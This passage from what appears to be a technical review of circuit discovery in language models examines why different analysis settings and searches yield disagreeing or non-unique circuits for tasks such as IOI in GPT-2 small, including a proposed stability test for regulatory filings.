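The 27% figure understates the problem because it includes the two largest circuit sizes, where the flip rate is zero. For circuits with up to 2,000 edges, the rate ranges from 34% to 58%. Without the two largest sizes, the overall flip rate among circuits of equal size is 45%.

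A regulator also couldn't count on reducing disagreement to 27% of pairs by prescribing a circuit size. Among the circuits that happened to have 100 edges, 58% of pairs disagreed, about as many as when the metric is fixed and size varies. Requiring every circuit to have 100 edges would add specifications that now produce circuits of other sizes, and nobody knows what statements those would produce at 100 edges.

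A third of the surviving specifications gave circuits with only 10 edges, far too few to connect the 26 heads of the hand-made IOI circuit. Accuracy rises with circuit size from 0.51 to 0.95, so the smallest circuits choose the right name at about chance level. Researchers who checked whether their circuit could do the task would probably not report one of these. The disagreement among these circuits is better evidence of a lenient threshold rule than of competing explanations of IOI.

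### Discovered circuits against random ones

Discovered circuits agree more often than random ones at sizes up to 200 edges. Averaged over all ten sizes, weighted by number of pairs, the flip rate is 27% for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones. So the search finds something that recurs across settings, even among circuits too small to do the task.

For circuits of 500 to 2,000 edges, the order reverses, and random circuits agree almost perfectly. We should expect this from random sampling. In GPT-2 small, about 57% of edges end in the last four layers or at the output. A random circuit of 10 edges has about 5.7 such edges on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6, so where most of its edges end can easily change from one draw to the next. A random circuit of 1,000 edges has about 573 on average, with a standard deviation of 16, so any statement based on where most of the edges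 are will nearly always be the same across draws.

Discovered circuits of 1,000 edges still disagree half the time, even though random error in individual edges would mostly average out at that size. The settings must therefore be leading the methods to select different parts of the model. This is better evidence than the headline figure that the choices matter, although it comes from only 928 specifications across the three sizes.

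### The 4% overlap

Mahale also compared the circuits edge by edge and found a median Jaccard overlap of 4% between two circuits. Mahale then used measures from Bayat Makou and colleagues to compare the circuits' right and wrong answers on individual prompts, which agreed little more than chance would predict.

The median overlap of 4% may be low mostly because the circuits differ in size, rather than because they are unrelated. We can calculate from the number of circuits at each size that 47% of all pairs could not overlap by more than 4%, even if the smaller circuit lay completely inside the larger. This almost guarantees a low median, whatever the circuits contain. The median overlap among circuits of the same size would be a much better test of whether they are related.

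### What the missing half could change

Mahale had to discard 52.3% of the specifications because they produced no statement. One of the seven discovery objectives that the library documents doesn't run on IOI. The losses were uneven across metrics, so some metrics have more weight in the results than they had in the original grid.

If all 8,279 discarded specifications had produced the most common statement, which is an extreme assumption, that statement's share would rise from 41% to 72%. The flip rate would fall to about 46%, so almost half the pairs would still disagree. The discards make the exact flip rate of 73.2% doubtful, but they can't account for all the disagreement.

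The surviving specifications aren't independent either. Short and colleagues warn that analyses with shared settings can produce similar results, which makes a finding look more robust than it is. Mahale's 15,840 specifications came from a sweep of 1,320 cells, with 12 specifications per cell. The flip rate still correctly describes this grid, but the 7,561 statements provide far fewer than 7,561 independent pieces of evidence.

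The study also covers only one model and one task. Mahale has pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared. The plan specifies 924 cells, three random seeds instead of five, and the criteria for a successful replication. The result is hard to predict because a model with a different architecture could concentrate the task in fewer layers or spread it over more.

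### Different answers or different questions?

A wide spread of results is less troubling if the analyses measured different quantities. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman) describes a project in which many teams analysed the same data and reached different results. A later reanalysis kept only the analyses that plausibly measured the same quantity, which greatly reduced the spread.

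The same criticism applies to Mahale's grid. The metric, the corrupted prompt and the replacement value all affect which question an analyst is asking, so two analysts who choose differently may find different circuits and both be right.

The flip rate is still 59.4% when the metric is fixed, so differences between metrics can't be the whole explanation. Isolating real disagreement would require fixing the metric, the corruption and the replacement value together, and varying only the seed and other technical settings. The flip rate would then measure how uncertain the answer to a single question is.

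For the regulatory question, though, mixing them is reasonable. Rohrer and colleagues accept analyses with different targets when the aim is to criticise a research practice and researchers might plausibly try any of them. A company that files a circuit can choose among all these settings, and a reader of the filing may not realise that another choice would have changed the question. Within this grid, the 73.2% is therefore a fair estimate of how much the filed statement depends on the analyst, but it overstates how uncertain we should be about the mechanism behind IOI.

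### A test for regulatory filings

Mahale proposes a criterion for deciding whether a statement is stable enough to file. The company first declares every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the code that turns circuits into statements. It then runs the whole set and calculates the share of the commonest statement,

$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N}.$$

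The statement passes at tolerance $\alpha$ if $\pi^* \ge 1-\alpha$. With a tolerance of 10%, at least 90% of specifications must agree. The IOI statement has $\pi^* = 0.411$, so it would pass only with a tolerance of at least 58.9%. The company must also report the flip rate, the share of discarded runs for each option, and separate results for groups such as circuits of equal size.

The main attraction of the proposal is that the regulator doesn't have to decide which metric or ablation is correct. Someone still has to set the tolerance and judge whether the declared list of settings is complete. Those judgements matter because the list determines $\pi^*$. Suppose one metric always gives "early layers" and another always gives "late layers", so $\pi^*$ is 0.5. Adding eight close variants of the first metric raises $\pi^*$ to 0.9 without any new evidence about the model.

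Requiring a citation for each option limits this kind of padding but doesn't prevent it. For example, AutoCircuit offers both the difference in logits and the difference in log-probabilities. These are the same number, so a list with both would count one search twice. Short and colleagues warn against the underlying mistake of treating a result as more likely to be true because more of the analyses produce it.

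A statement can also pass because it contains almost no information. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges in Mahale's study produced the same statement, which gives a perfect $\pi^*$ of 1, but random circuits of that size agreed perfectly too. Requiring companies to also report $\pi^*$ for random circuits of the same sizes, as Mahale's study makes possible, would make it harder for such statements to pass.

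The amount of compute required is another obstacle. Mahale says the calculation takes little compute compared with the sweep that produces the circuits, but a company that would otherwise have run one search has to run the sweep as well. Short and colleagues note that researchers can run a sample of the combinations when the full set is too large. A random sample of a few hundred specifications would estimate $\pi^*$ to within a few percentage points, precise enough to reject a statement with a share of 41%.

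## Can very different subgraphs score equally well?

Very different subgraphs can score equally well, although the main example in a language model is not clear-cut. In networks small enough for an exhaustive search, dozens of subgraphs often reproduce the output perfectly. In GPT-2 small, a search that penalises reused edges found two circuits that each get every IOI prompt right and share fewer than one edge in ten. But in 20 further runs of this search, every circuit contained the same three-edge path. That path solves most of the prompts by itself, probably through a shortcut that exists only because the researchers set everything else to zero.

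### Counting every circuit in a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to test every subgraph. A typical network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It learned a logic gate such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. The researchers ran each subgraph without the network's other neurons and connections, and called it perfect if it always gave the right output.

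One XOR network had 85 perfect circuits among the $2^{18}=262{,}144$ subsets of its $6+9+3=18$ connections. Networks of this size had 52 perfect circuits on average when the training inputs were exact, and 29 when the inputs contained random noise.

To show the effect of network size, Méloux and colleagues counted explanations instead of circuits. An explanation is a circuit plus a logic gate for each of its neurons, and we can often interpret the same neuron as different gates. For example, one neuron's output is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when only one is, and highest when neither is. If we count outputs above −0.003 as 1, the neuron computes "not both". If we count only outputs above 0.321 as 1, it computes "neither".

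As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These are undercounts, because the researchers only tested circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations, so redundancy doesn't have to come from training.

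None of these counts measures how different the circuits are. If a network has seven connections that we can drop in any combination without changing the output, it has at least $2^7=128$ perfect circuits, all with the same core. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, but 12 such connections would be enough to produce that many.

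### A penalty for reusing edges

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* looks for different circuits directly. It builds on DiscoGP, the mask-learning method from *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024), which keeps edge $e$ with probability $\sigma(l_e)$. Once a first run has found a circuit with edges $R$, the next run minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}} + \frac{\lambda_s}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\sigma(l_e) + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \frac{\lambda_o}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e).$$

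The first two terms reward doing the task with few edges. The third, the completeness loss, is low when the rest of the model fails at the task. The last term, which is new, raises the penalty on an edge from $\lambda_s/|E|$ to $(\lambda_s+\lambda_o)/|E|$ if the first circuit already uses it. The added penalty is finite, so an edge without a good substitute can still stay.

The two-copy model shows the effect. Without a surcharge, mask learning keeps whichever copy starts with the higher probability. Suppose the first run kept $A$, and the second run adds a surcharge $o$ to it. The gap between the two probabilities then changes at the rate

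$$(1-b-c-o) - (1-a-c) = a-b-o.$$

If $a$ starts at 0.55 and $b$ at 0.45, an extra penalty of 0.2 makes this rate negative. $B$ then overtakes $A$, and the second run returns the other copy.

### Two circuits for the IOI task

With this penalty, DiscoGP found two standalone circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
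| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the model | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 edges, which gives an overlap of 0.041. The paper calls this "close to the overlap expected by chance", but two random circuits of these sizes would share about

$$\frac{1{,}158 \times 1{,}289}{32{,}491} \approx 46$$

edges, for an overlap of 0.019. The standard deviation is about 6.5 edges, so 96 is more than seven standard deviations above chance, even though the penalty was pushing the overlap down. The broader claim survives this correction, since over 90% of each circuit's edges are missing from the other. The shared edges are mostly in the early layers.

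This pair is also unusually distinct. In a separate series of 20 penalised runs, the first two circuits shared 213 edges, an overlap of 0.129, compared with 0.185 without the penalty.

The last row of the table is harder to explain with two independent mechanisms. Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges in place, yet the remaining model does no better than guessing. In the two-copy model, removing $A$ does no harm because $B$ still works. Here, either circuit B can't work without some of the 96 edges it shares with circuit A, or the other 30,000 or so edges interfere with it once circuit A is gone.

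The search itself favours this outcome because the completeness loss penalises any circuit whose removal leaves a working alternative. In the two-copy model, it would penalise both $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$, since removing either one leaves the other copy working.

### Other tasks

The paper repeats the experiment on Docstring and several grammar tasks. Each row below compares two circuits, and component overlap counts the heads and MLPs that both include.

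| Task | Example of the choice | Accuracy | Edge overlap | Edge overlap without the penalty | Component overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Mary or John | 100%, 100% | 0.041 | 0.185 | 0.64 |
| Pronoun gender | "Margaret is describing" herself or himself | 96.0%, 95.3% | 0.062 | 0.210 | 0.62 |
| Pronoun number | "Ruth wasn't discussing" herself or themselves | 98.0%, 91.3% | 0.053 | 0.211 | 0.61 |
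| Noun number | "This woman sees these" eyes or eye | 100%, 96.2% | 0.058 | 0.228 | 0.55 |
| Noun number, irregular | "Guy wouldn't argue about that" hypothesis or hypotheses | 100%, 99.0% | 0.062 | 0.197 | 0.49 |
| Docstring | One argument name or another | 98.9%, 100% | 0.110 | 0.213 | 0.93 |

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also describes these edge overlaps as close to chance, but the gap between observed and chance overlap is wider here than on IOI. If the circuits are about as large as the average in the 20-run series, chance would give overlaps between 0.006 and 0.016 on the other five tasks, so the observed overlaps are roughly five to ten times higher.

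The higher component overlap shows that the circuits connect many of the same components in different ways. It isn't strong evidence of a shared mechanism, because each circuit uses so much of the model. The two IOI circuits contain 68% and 73% of the components, and two random selections of those sizes would have an overlap of 0.54.

### Twenty circuits per task

The paper then ran the search 20 times for each task, with and without the penalty. The IOI results are below, with random circuits for comparison.

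| | Without the penalty | With the penalty | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average edges per circuit | 987 | 929 | 987 |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% | – |
| Edges in all 20 circuits | 20 | 11 | 0 |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 6,560 | 7,382 | about 15,000 |
| Average number of circuits that use such an edge | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

On the other tasks, the penalised circuits shared 9 to 37 edges, and their average accuracies ranged from 94% to 99%. The paper concludes that the runs don't converge on a common core, and gives a theorem to explain why many different circuits can fit.

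However, the number of edges shared by all 20 circuits can be small even when the circuits are similar. Suppose the model has a core of 300 edges and each run independently finds each edge with a probability of 90%. Only $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ of the core, or about 36 edges, would appear in all 20 circuits, even though every circuit contained most of it.

The last row of the table gives a fairer comparison. Without the penalty, an edge that appears in any of the 20 circuits appears in about three of them on average. That average would be 20 if every run found the same circuit and 1.3 if the runs picked edges at random, so the circuits are much closer to random selections than to a single answer. But even with the penalty, the 20 circuits together use only about half the edges that random circuits of their size would cover.

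The paper found the same pattern in Pythia-160M, where 20 penalised IOI circuits averaged 2,215 edges and shared only 39. Their average accuracy was about 80%, so they are weaker evidence that very different circuits can perform a task equally well.

### What the accuracy score leaves out

Accuracy only measures whether the circuit gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one, not how much higher. GPT-2 small's average logit difference is 3.56, but a circuit with a difference of 0.01 on every prompt would still score 100%. So would a circuit that gave both names almost no probability and some other word a high probability, as long as the right name still ranked above the wrong one.

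The dataset also contains only prompts that the full model gets right, so the test can't show whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. The fidelity loss measures how well a circuit does the task, not how closely it matches the model's output, so two circuits with perfect accuracy can still differ in how closely they match it. Measuring each circuit's KL divergence from the full model would show whether they describe the model equally well.

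The other issue is zero ablation. Each IOI circuit runs with about 96% of the model's edges set to zero, so the remaining components may receive inputs that never occur in normal use. Wang and colleagues used averages instead of zeros in their original IOI study because zero ablation had given them noisy results.

### A circuit with three edges

The 11 edges that all 20 penalised IOI circuits share are enough to get more than 90% of the prompts right on their own. The researchers tested subsets of these edges and found that three of them, which form a single path, still reach 86.7%:

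$$\text{input} \to \text{MLP 0} \to \text{value input of head 10.7} \to \text{output}.$$

Head 10.7 is a surprising place to find the answer because it is one of the two negative name movers, which push the output away from the correct name in the full model. When Wang and colleagues replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a three-name prompt, the logit difference went up.

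McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Copy Suppression* that when earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, head 10.7 normally attends to that word and lowers its logit. On an IOI prompt, the name movers promote "Mary", so the head attends to "Mary" and makes the model less confident in it. They also tested the head when it attends to only one token, using the output of MLP 0 as that token's representation. This is the same route as in the three-edge circuit. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the token was among the ten that the head suppressed most.

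The three-edge circuit keeps this suppression but cuts everything that tells the head where to attend. The head's query and key inputs are zero at every position, so it should attend equally to every token in the prompt. Suppose it would lower a name's logit by $u$ if it gave that name all its attention, and the prompt has $n$ tokens. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so

$$\ell_{\text{Mary}} - \ell_{\text{John}} = -\frac{u}{n} - \left(-\frac{2u}{n}\right) = \frac{u}{n} > 0.$$

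The circuit would then rank "Mary" above "John" only because "John" appears more often, and it wouldn't need the S-inhibition heads or the name movers. But the head may suppress some names more strongly than others. If it suppresses "Mary" more than twice as strongly as "John", the circuit ranks the wrong name higher.

This explanation is inferred from the head's known behaviour, not measured. If it is right, the three-edge circuit is a shortcut created by zero ablation, and the head's role is the reverse of its role in the full model. The circuit would also suppress both names rather than predict "Mary", so a name that isn't in the prompt should usually get a higher probability than either.

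We could test this by mentioning "Mary" a second time earlier in the prompt. Both names would then appear twice, and the circuit's accuracy should fall to about chance. We could also give the head its average query and key inputs instead of zeros and see whether the circuit still works.

The shortcut would also change how to interpret the 20 runs. All the penalised circuits contain this path, and without it they do little better than guessing. The 11 edges they share are only 0.15% of all the edges the circuits use, but they account for most of the measured performance. The circuits may therefore differ mainly in edges that raise accuracy from about 87% to nearly 100%.

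### Is any edge indispensable?

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that none of the three edges is indispensable. Part of the evidence comes from removing them from the full model:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The full model doesn't need any one of these edges. The paper also states that removing one edge from the three-edge circuit leaves the circuit's performance essentially unchanged, but the experiment doesn't test that, because it keeps all the model's other edges. The three-edge circuit needs every edge, because cutting any of them breaks its only path from the input to the output.

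A group of edges can also be indispensable even if no single edge in it is. In the two-copy model, we can remove either copy but not both. The IOI results look similar, since the researchers had to split the task by name order before the search found accurate circuits without the three edges.

The results for two edges are hard to explain, though. If the edges mattered only as a path, removing one would break it and removing a second would make no further difference. For the last two edges, once the head's direct edge to the output is gone, the information the head reads from MLP 0 can reach the output only through MLP 10 and the components in layer 11. It is hard to see how removing this information could lower accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%, especially when the head normally works against the right answer. These figures need to be replicated before they are used as evidence about how the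 model works.

### Every subset of 12 neurons

Yavuz's second study provides evidence that doesn't depend on mask learning or zero ablation. It uses two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify the main character, Simba, and then name his father's killer, Scar.

For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer counted as flipped if the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar". Twelve random neurons from the same layers never flipped an answer.

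A group of 12 neurons has only $2^{12}=4{,}096$ subsets, so Yavuz tested them all and looked for pairs of flipping subsets that shared no neurons.

| Model | Questions that the full group flips | Neurons in the smallest flipping subset | Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 | 7 of 8 |

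Disjoint subsets could each flip the answer in 17 of 28 cases. They were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer's original lead was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the exact split is only suggestive.

Still, we should expect a pattern like this. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by one logit and the effects add up. If the lead is 2.5, any three neurons flip the answer, and the group contains four disjoint sets of three. If the lead is 6.5, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven overlap because there are only 12. The neurons work the same way in both cases, but only in the second would the group seem to have no disjoint alternatives.

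The results cover only alternatives within the 12 chosen neurons, so there could be others elsewhere in the model. Yavuz identified the disjoint pairs from the logits, without checking what the model wrote. For the Lion King question, Yavuz did check four small subsets in Qwen3-1.7B. All four made the model write "Simba", but they contained the same two neurons.

Unlike the IOI circuits, which have to produce the right answer without the rest of the model, these flipping subsets only have to push an otherwise intact model towards a wrong one. Some of that push is general disruption. Activations from two-step questions unrelated to Simba removed a median of 85% to 92% of the right answer's lead, depending on the model.

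## Why do so many different subgraphs fit?

Different subgraphs can fit because faithfulness is too weak a test to separate them, because the model contains redundant components, or because there are so many subgraphs that some match by coincidence. All three explanations can be true of the same model. There is good evidence for the first two. A theorem supports the third, but it guarantees much less than it seems to.

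### A proof that faithfulness can't choose

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves the first point with the two-copy model, in which $A$ and $B$ both copy the input $X$ and the output is "$A$ or $B$". Three of the four possible circuits, $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$, are perfectly faithful, so they tie, and only the empty circuit makes errors.

Requiring the smallest circuit removes $\{A, B\}$, the only circuit that contains everything the model uses, and still leaves both $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$. Swapping the names of the two nodes turns $\{A\}$ into $\{B\}$ but doesn't change the model. Any rule that ignores the names must therefore give both circuits the same score, whether it rewards small size, simplicity or anything else.

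Interventions on single nodes can distinguish these circuits, as the comparison of noising and denoising showed. When $A$ is forced to 1, the full model outputs 1 but the circuit $\{B\}$ still outputs $X$. If $X$ is 1 with probability $p$, $\{B\}$ is wrong on these tests with probability $1-p$. If a share $w$ of all tests force $A$ to 1, the average error of $\{B\}$ is therefore at least $w(1-p)$, which is above zero as long as $X$ is sometimes 0. The same argument applies to $\{A\}$ and tests that force $B$ to 1. Only $\{A, B\}$, which is identical to the model, has no error. A circuit that passes a set of tests also passes any subset of them, so adding tests can reduce the number of perfect circuits but never increase it.

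In this model we know which interventions to add. Nobody knows that in advance for a language model.

Wang and colleagues described the same problem in 2022, using the example of two identical circuits, $A$ and $B$, joined by an "or". To address it, they proposed a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. The circuit $\{A\}$ fails this test because removing $A$ leaves nothing in the circuit, while the full model still has $B$.

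A simpler IOI circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, had a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so faithfulness alone would favour the simpler one. But removing whole classes of heads hurt the simpler circuit's performance much more than the full model's. The 26-head circuit passed this test but failed a harder one. A search for the most damaging sets of heads found some whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between circuit and model, or 87% of the original logit difference.

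### Backup parts

Wang and colleagues added backup heads to the IOI circuit after they removed all three name movers at once and found, to their surprise, that the logit difference fell by only 5%. They looked for heads that directly affected the output after the removal and picked the eight strongest. In the undamaged model, four of these behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

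Heads that do different things across all text can have the same effect on a narrow set of prompts. These eight heads may be an example, since Wang and colleagues thought training was unlikely to produce exact duplicates. If so, some IOI circuits that score the same on the current prompts should score differently on more varied ones.

Interchangeable parts quickly multiply the number of circuits. If a task has five steps and two interchangeable parts for each step, choosing one part per step gives $2^5 = 32$ circuits.

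In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. On 1,209 factual prompts, they measured each layer's direct effect, meaning its effect on the top answer's logit with every other layer held fixed. They then replaced one layer's output with its output from other prompts and remeasured the later layers' direct effects. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more than before. When they replaced a middle layer's output, the later layers together made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

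Wang and colleagues guessed that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so its backups must have another cause. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself may occasionally break components, but they call this conjecture.

Some of the compensation happens without a backup. Late MLPs in the Chinchilla model tend to lower the top answer's logit, and they lower it less when an earlier layer stops raising it. If a layer adds 10 to the logit and a later MLP subtracts 4 in response, removing the layer also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 6 instead of 10. No other part has taken over the layer's job, even though 40% of the damage appears to have been repaired. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23 of 32, almost the entire response was of this kind.

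McDougall and colleagues found both kinds in the IOI task. When the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the two negative name movers attend to it less and so suppress it less, which accounts for 39% of the self-repair. Backup heads attend to it more and raise its logit.

This opposition between layers also occurs in ordinary runs, when nothing has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 would mean unrelated and −1 exactly opposite). The correction grew roughly in proportion to the earlier layer's output. The paper didn't find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the IOI backups.

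### Are the circuits backups, or do they run together?

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that its low-overlap circuits differ from backups because they are "already present and active during standard model operation". Its experiments don't establish this, because they run each circuit with every other edge set to zero, which is when a backup would switch on.

Changing one node in the two-copy model shows the difficulty. Let $B := X \text{ and not } A$, so that $B$ is on only when $A$ is off.

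| Input $X = 1$ | Two copies running together | $A$ with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ in a normal run | 1 | 1 |
| $B$ in a normal run | 1 | 0 |
| Output without $A$ | 1 | 1 |
| Output without $B$ | 1 | 1 |
| Output without either | 0 | 0 |

Forcing a node to 1 doesn't separate the two models either. Forcing $A$ to any value $a$ makes both models output "$a$ or $X$", and forcing $B$ to $b$ makes both output "$b$ or $X$". No experiment that sets these nodes and measures only the output can tell the models apart. The richer test from the proof correctly selects $\{A, B\}$ in both cases, but it can't show whether $B$ normally does anything.

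To find out, we have to look at $B$ itself while $A$ is working. For the IOI circuits, we would run GPT-2 normally and measure how much the edges unique to each circuit contribute to the logit difference.

### Many subsets, few different sums

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also offers a mathematical reason to expect many circuits, which doesn't need spare parts. The argument goes as follows.

1. Assume that each edge $e$ adds a fixed amount $J_e(x)$ to the logits on prompt $x$. A circuit's logits are then a starting value plus a sum over its edges:
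$$z^C(x) \approx z^{\varnothing}(x) + \sum_{e \in C} J_e(x).$$
2. List these logits for every prompt, giving $D$ numbers per circuit, where $D$ is the number of prompts times the number of outputs. If no edge contributes more than $B$ to any of them, the contributions of $s$ edges add up to something between $-sB$ and $sB$.
3. Divide each range into bins of width $\delta$. There are at most $(\lceil 2sB/\delta \rceil + 1)^D$ combinations of bins. If there are more $s$-edge circuits than combinations, two circuits must land in the same one, so their logits differ by at most $\delta$.
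4. If there are enough circuits per combination, two of them must also have a low overlap, because only a limited number of subsets overlap heavily with any given one.
5. Assume that the full model's answer leads every other answer by at least $\gamma$. If a circuit's logits are all within less than $\gamma/2$ of the full model's, the circuit gives the same answer.

Step 1 starts from the output of the model with every edge removed. The paper starts from the full model's logits instead, which counts the kept edges twice, but this cancels out when we compare two circuits.

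A small example shows the idea. Suppose a model has eight edges, which add these amounts to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John":

| Edge | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | −1.7 | −2.3 |

The full model's logit difference is 4.0. The circuits $\{a, b, c\}$ and $\{d, e, f\}$ each give 4.0 too, although they share no edges. This is possible only because $g$ and $h$ lower the logit difference. If every contribution were positive, two disjoint circuits could not both reach the full total, although both could still give the right answer.

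The same table shows a gap in the proof. The circuits $\{a, h\}$ and $\{e, g\}$ also share no edges and have equal sums, but each sum is −0.4, so both output "John". Counting bins shows that, under the theorem's conditions, two circuits match each other, but not that either matches the full model. The paper assumes this closeness to the model in one place and asserts it without proof in another, so the theorem doesn't establish that the matching circuits are faithful.

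### How much does the counting guarantee?

Each new prompt multiplies the number of bins, so the argument weakens quickly as the prompt set grows. GPT-2 small has about $10^{1{,}937}$ subsets of 1,000 edges. If no edge changes the logit difference by more than 0.1, and two sums count as equal when they differ by at most 0.1, there are 2,001 bins per prompt. At least two subsets must then match on every prompt in a set of up to 586 prompts.

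That pair could share almost all its edges. If we require an overlap of at most 0.1, the guarantee covers only 26 prompts, or 37 if the tolerance is ten times looser. If the circuits have to match on all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, it covers none. These figures are generous, since the proof itself counts only one edge per head or MLP, which makes 156 in GPT-2 small.

Matches can still exist where the theorem no longer guarantees them, because real sums bunch together instead of spreading evenly over the bins. But the theorem doesn't explain why circuits with an overlap of 0.041 exist for IOI.

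### Do edge contributions really add up?

The proof leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each component receives it. McGrath and colleagues show that the final normalisation in their model divides the sum of layer outputs by $\sigma$, the root mean square of the whole stream, so the logits are additive in those outputs only while $\sigma$ stays fixed.

Suppose the stream has two coordinates, 3 and 4, and only the first affects the answer. Then $\sigma = \sqrt{(9+16)/2} = 3.54$, and the first coordinate becomes $3/3.54 = 0.85$. If we remove the component that wrote the 4, $\sigma$ falls to 2.12 and the first coordinate becomes 1.41. Removing a component that carried no information about the answer therefore raises the answer's score by two-thirds. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) identifies this rescaling as one source of self-repair,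 since ablating a head changes the final scale, which offsets part of the loss.

The final rescaling is only a small problem for the theorem when the metric is accuracy. In a model like Chinchilla, it multiplies every logit by the same positive number, so the highest-scoring answer stays the same. The rescaling inside the network is a bigger problem because it changes what later heads and MLPs compute.

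Attention is a bigger problem because a head's attention score multiplies a query by a key, so an edge into the query has no effect without the edges that supply the key. If the query and key are both 1, the score is 1, and removing either lowers it by 1. Adding these two effects gives a predicted drop of 2 when both are removed, but the score drops by only 1.

A linear approximation can still be good for small changes, but removing 96% of a model's edges, as the IOI circuits do, isn't a small change. Backup heads are further evidence against additivity, because their contributions aren't fixed: they start working only after other heads are removed. The proportional corrections that Patrawala and colleagues found are less of a problem for additivity, since $J_e$ can include a later layer's response if that response is linear.

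Someone could test the assumption directly by removing edges one at a time and in groups, then checking whether the change in logit difference from removing each group equals the sum of the changes from removing its edges individually. The test should include groups as large as the ones that circuit discovery removes.

### Non-uniqueness or noise?

In all of these explanations, several circuits are equally good, so even a perfect search on unlimited data would not single one out. Noise is a different problem, in which one circuit is best but the researcher misses it because the edge scores come from too few prompts or from a poor estimate.

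The clearest evidence that many different circuits can fit the same network comes from Méloux and colleagues, who tested every subgraph of tiny networks that compute XOR. They found 85 perfect circuits in one network. Neither sampling nor a poor search can explain this result, since XOR has only four possible inputs and the search was exhaustive.

In language models, some of the variation is noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced it by changing how EAP-IG scores edges. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by its average gradient. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the change in each small step by the gradient at that step and adds the products. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 3 in the first step, where the gradient is 1, and from 3 to 4 in the second, where the gradient is 0. CEAP gives the true effect, $1 \times 3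 + 0 \times 1 = 3$, while EAP-IG gives $4 \times 0.5 = 2$.

Wu and colleagues ran CEAP and EAP-IG on four samples of 1,000 prompts, keeping each sentence template separate. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did overall, and often more, and were about as faithful. Both methods used the same models and prompts, so the disagreement that CEAP removes can't have come from a model having more than one circuit for a task.

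They also found that circuits vary with the prompt template. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits for single prompts overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. More prompts wouldn't merge the groups, so this variation isn't noise. It also isn't non-uniqueness, where several circuits explain the same prompts, because these circuits explain different ones.

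Strictly, one circuit is the best even if it scores only slightly better than the next. If two circuits have KL divergences of 0.100 and 0.101, researchers with enough data could always identify the first as better, but few would call the second wrong.

The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What we should see |
|---|---|
| Noise | Circuits from separate samples become more alike as the samples grow |
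| Different circuits for different prompts | Circuits agree within a template, however many templates disagree |
| Weak test | Interventions on single components rule out most of the tied circuits |
| Backup parts | Each circuit works alone, but only one contributes much in a normal run |
| Pathways that run together | Both circuits contribute in a normal run |
| Coincidental sums | Ties break on new prompts, or when circuits must match more outputs |

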